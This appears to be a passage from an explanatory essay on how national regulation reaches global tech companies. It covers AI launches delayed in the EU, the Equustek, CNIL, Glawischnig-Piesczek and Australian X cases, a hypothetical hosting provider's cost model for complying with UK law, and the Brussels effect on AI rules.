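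### AI products withheld from Europe

AI developers have also held products back from countries whose rules worried them. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. OpenAI restored access four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and a question about users' ages.

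Other companies have delayed launches in the whole EU:

| Product | Reason for the delay | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | The Irish data regulator had not received Google's assessment of the privacy risks | Arrived in July 2023, two months after a launch in 180 other countries and territories |
| Meta AI, an assistant | The Irish regulator asked Meta to postpone training on Europeans' posts | Arrived in March 2025, nine months after the pause, at first only for text |
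| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Apple objected to EU competition rules that require its products to work with rivals' | Arrived in spring 2025, five months after the American launch |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | Meta called European regulation unpredictable | Meta's licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 excluded companies and residents in the EU |

In most of these cases, European users got the product within a year. None of the delays was mainly about the AI Act. The Irish regulator raised concerns about data protection, Apple complained about competition law, and Meta told the news site Axios that its difficulty was training on Europeans' data under the GDPR. These examples therefore don't establish that the AI Act generally keeps AI out of Europe.

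A company's stated reason may also be a bargaining position. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, thought Apple's delay in releasing AI features in the EU showed that the company knew they would harm competition. Apple replied that opening the features to rivals could endanger users' privacy. Each side had an interest in its own explanation, and Apple eventually released most of the features there.

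Meta's exclusion for Llama did not apply to people in the EU who used another company's product built on the models. A developer that wants to avoid being the model's provider under the AI Act would have to exclude those products as well.

### Google and Equustek

A company that geoblocks a country relies on the authorities there accepting a local block, but courts sometimes order companies to remove material for users everywhere.

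Equustek, a small Canadian firm, made devices that let industrial machines from different manufacturers communicate. It accused a distributor, Datalink, of selling Equustek's products as its own and using Equustek's trade secrets to build a competing device. Courts in British Columbia ordered Datalink to stop. Datalink left the province and kept selling online from an unknown location.

Google removed 345 of Datalink's pages from the results on google.ca, but Datalink moved its offers to new pages. A judge then ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from its results worldwide. Google objected that it had done nothing wrong and that a Canadian court should not decide what people in other countries could find.

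In June 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order by seven votes to two. Justice Rosalie Abella reasoned that most of Datalink's sales were to customers outside Canada, so an order limited to Canadian searches would not stop the harm. She also reasoned that Google could easily remove the results. Google had not shown that obeying the order would break another country's law, she wrote, and it could ask the Canadian court to change the order if it found such a conflict. Abella also thought that websites set up to break court orders raised no serious question of free speech.

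The two dissenting judges objected that the order would in practice be permanent, although the case against Datalink had not yet gone to trial. They also doubted that the order would work, since people could find Datalink's websites without Google.

Google sued in federal court in California, and Equustek did not defend the case. In November 2017 Judge Edward Davila temporarily barred Equustek from enforcing the Canadian order in the United States, and in December he made the ban permanent. He relied on the protection Section 230 gives online services, and thought the Canadian order threatened free speech on the global internet.

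Google then asked the court in British Columbia to lift its order. The judge refused in April 2018 because Davila had not found that obeying the order would break American law. The California ruling meant only that American courts would not enforce the order. Google could obey it without breaking American law, and had good reason to because it did business in Canada.

### Two European rulings

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on worldwide removal twice within ten days in 2019, and left the question partly open both times. *Google v. CNIL* concerned people's right to have a search engine remove certain links from the results for their name. In 2015, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, told Google to remove such links from every version of its search engine. Google removed them from its European versions and offered to hide them from people searching in the country concerned. The CNIL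 fined it €100,000.

On 24 September 2019, the judges held that EU law did not require Google to remove the links worldwide. Many countries outside the EU do not recognise a right to have such links removed, and others may balance privacy against the public's access to information differently. Nothing in the legislation suggested that the EU had meant to set that balance for the whole world. Google did have to remove the links from its versions for all member states and prevent, or at least seriously discourage, people in the EU from finding them.

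The judges added that EU law did not forbid worldwide removal either, so a national authority could order it after weighing the interests involved. But France's highest administrative court cancelled the fine in 2020, because no French law gave the CNIL the power to order worldwide removal.

In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook*, an Austrian Green politician wanted Facebook to remove a user's post and others like it. The post shared an article about her party's refugee policy and called her a "corrupt oaf", among other things, and Austrian courts found it defamatory.

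On 3 October 2019, the EU judges held that a national court could order Facebook to remove identical posts, and posts with essentially the same message if Facebook did not have to assess each one for itself. They also held that the E-Commerce Directive did not prevent a worldwide order, because it set no geographical limit. Member states only had to respect international law, but the judges did not explain what that required.

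The two rulings are compatible because *CNIL* concerned what EU law requires and *Glawischnig-Piesczek* concerned what it allows. But they leave the national court to decide whether a company must apply an order worldwide. The Digital Services Act has since narrowed that discretion a little. An authority that orders a service to act against illegal content must limit the order's geographical reach to what is strictly necessary.

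### Australia and X

On 15 April 2024, a teenager stabbed a bishop during a livestreamed service in a Sydney church. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, ordered X to remove 65 posts with video of the attack. X blocked them in Australia but left them up for everyone else.

The Commissioner argued that this was not enough because about a quarter of Australians used VPNs. The Federal Court temporarily ordered X to hide the posts worldwide. On 13 May, Justice Geoffrey Kennett refused to extend that order.

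The Australian law required X to take "all reasonable steps" to remove the material. Kennett accepted that X could reasonably choose to remove the posts everywhere, but not that the law could make it do so. The Commissioner's reading would have let an Australian official decide what people in every other country could see. Kennett thought that most countries would ignore or resent such an order, and that Parliament could not have intended it. He added that an American court would probably not enforce it against X. The Commissioner dropped the case in June.

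Kennett and Abella disagreed about how much it matters that a local order can be evaded. Abella extended the Canadian order to the whole world because a local one would not stop Datalink's sales. Kennett accepted that some Australians would still see the video, because preventing this would have meant controlling what people in other countries could watch.

The difference in subject matter justifies much of this. Most countries forbid a company to steal a rival's trade secrets, so few would object to the removals Google had to make for Equustek. Countries disagree far more about violent news footage and insults to politicians. If Australia could order the video removed for Americans, Russia could claim the same right over reports about its war in Ukraine. A local block should therefore be the normal remedy, with worldwide orders reserved for material that is illegal almost everywhere, such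 as images of child abuse.

A company with no business in the country can largely ignore the dispute over worldwide orders. If a British court told 4chan to delete a post worldwide, 4chan would probably refuse, as it has refused to pay Ofcom's fines.

### The example company's choice

The hosting provider that left London can comply with British law, withdraw by blocking British visitors, or ignore the law. It earns £2 million a year in the UK, and complying would cost £500,000. These are the possible results for one year:

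| Choice | What happens | UK revenue left after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Keeps its British users | £1.5 million |
| Withdraw | Loses its British users | None |
| Ignore the law | Nothing | £2 million |
| Ignore the law | Ofcom seizes the £300,000 bank account | £1.7 million |
| Ignore the law | A block or boycott ends all UK revenue | None |
| Ignore the law | Both | A loss of £300,000 |

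Suppose the chance of losing all UK revenue in a given year is *p*. If the company ignores the law and Ofcom seizes nothing, its expected revenue is (1 − *p*) × £2 million, which is more than £1.5 million only if *p* is below 25%. If Ofcom is certain to seize the £300,000 that year, the company can expect to keep (1 − *p*) × £2 million − £300,000, which is more than £1.5 million only if *p* is below 10%.

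The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The company cares only about its average financial result over one year.
- Complying removes the risk of penalties and does not drive users away.
- If the company loses its UK revenue, it loses the whole year's.
- Ofcom cannot collect anything beyond the £300,000.
- The dispute does not affect the other £18 million the company earns.

The one-year limit matters most. If the company could never regain the British market after losing it, ignoring the law for five years would pay more only if the yearly chance of losing the market were below about 9%. If the £300,000 were also seized in the first year, that chance would have to be below about 8%.

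Ofcom has not used a blocking order so far, so the chance of a block has been low. On these figures alone, ignoring the law has probably been more profitable than complying. A block would become more likely if Parliament gave Ofcom the wider powers Ofcom wants. The company could also lose revenue without being blocked. If the British firms that buy half of its UK advertising and subscriptions left after a public fine, the company would have £1 million, less than if it had complied. The calculation does not include any harm to the people the Act protects.

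Withdrawing is the worst choice for this company unless it is almost sure to lose the market anyway. Even with the seizure, ignoring the law has a better expected result until *p* reaches 85%. Withdrawal makes more sense for a service whose British revenue is smaller than the cost of complying. A hobby forum that receives £300 a year from British members would lose money by paying for an hour or two of legal advice, so blocking British users is the cheapest way to obey the law.

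### The Brussels effect

A company that decides to comply must also choose whether to follow the rules only where they apply or everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argued in 2012 that companies often follow EU rules worldwide, a pattern she called the Brussels effect. In Schrepel's summary, they do this because running two systems can cost more than running one.

Bradford expects the effect only when the market is too large to abandon and the regulator can enforce strict rules. The rules must also concern something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers, because a company can relocate its factory or money but not its customers. Finally, treating the market separately must be impractical or expensive.

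Microsoft and Facebook responded to the GDPR in opposite ways. In 2018 Microsoft extended the regulation's main rights to customers worldwide. Just before the GDPR came into force, Facebook changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America had a contract with its American company instead of its Irish one, which put them outside the regulation's reach. Facebook could do this because a company can easily use different contracts in different countries.

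AI models are harder to divide by region. A developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training would not want to train a separate model for Europe. If EU rules lead it to respect copyright opt-outs or test a model for dangerous abilities, users everywhere get the resulting model. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that parts of the EU's AI rules would spread this way.

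There is some evidence that they were right. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all signed the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models, which includes commitments on safety and copyright. South Korea's AI law, like the EU's, requires some foreign companies to appoint a local representative and gives extra duties to developers of the largest models.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already published their own safety policies before the code existed, so it may have changed their behaviour very little. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Schrepel's count of EU acts that reach foreign companies doesn't show what those companies do outside Europe, because it measures only how far the laws extend.

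The products withheld from Europe are evidence against a strong Brussels effect. Apple and Meta released their assistants elsewhere first and dealt with Europe separately, rather than changing them for everyone to suit European regulators. A company can switch a feature off by country at little cost, even when it cannot afford to train two models. The EU also weakened its influence in 2026 by postponing the duties for high-risk systems, since companies have less reason to adopt a standard early if its start date keeps changing.

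The effect is therefore most plausible for training and testing, and least plausible for features that users see, such as age checks. If the hosting provider introduced British age checks for everyone and they drove away only 5% of its business outside Britain, it would lose £900,000 a year, nearly twice what it spends on complying with British law. It would do better to check ages only in Britain, using the same location database it would need to block the country.
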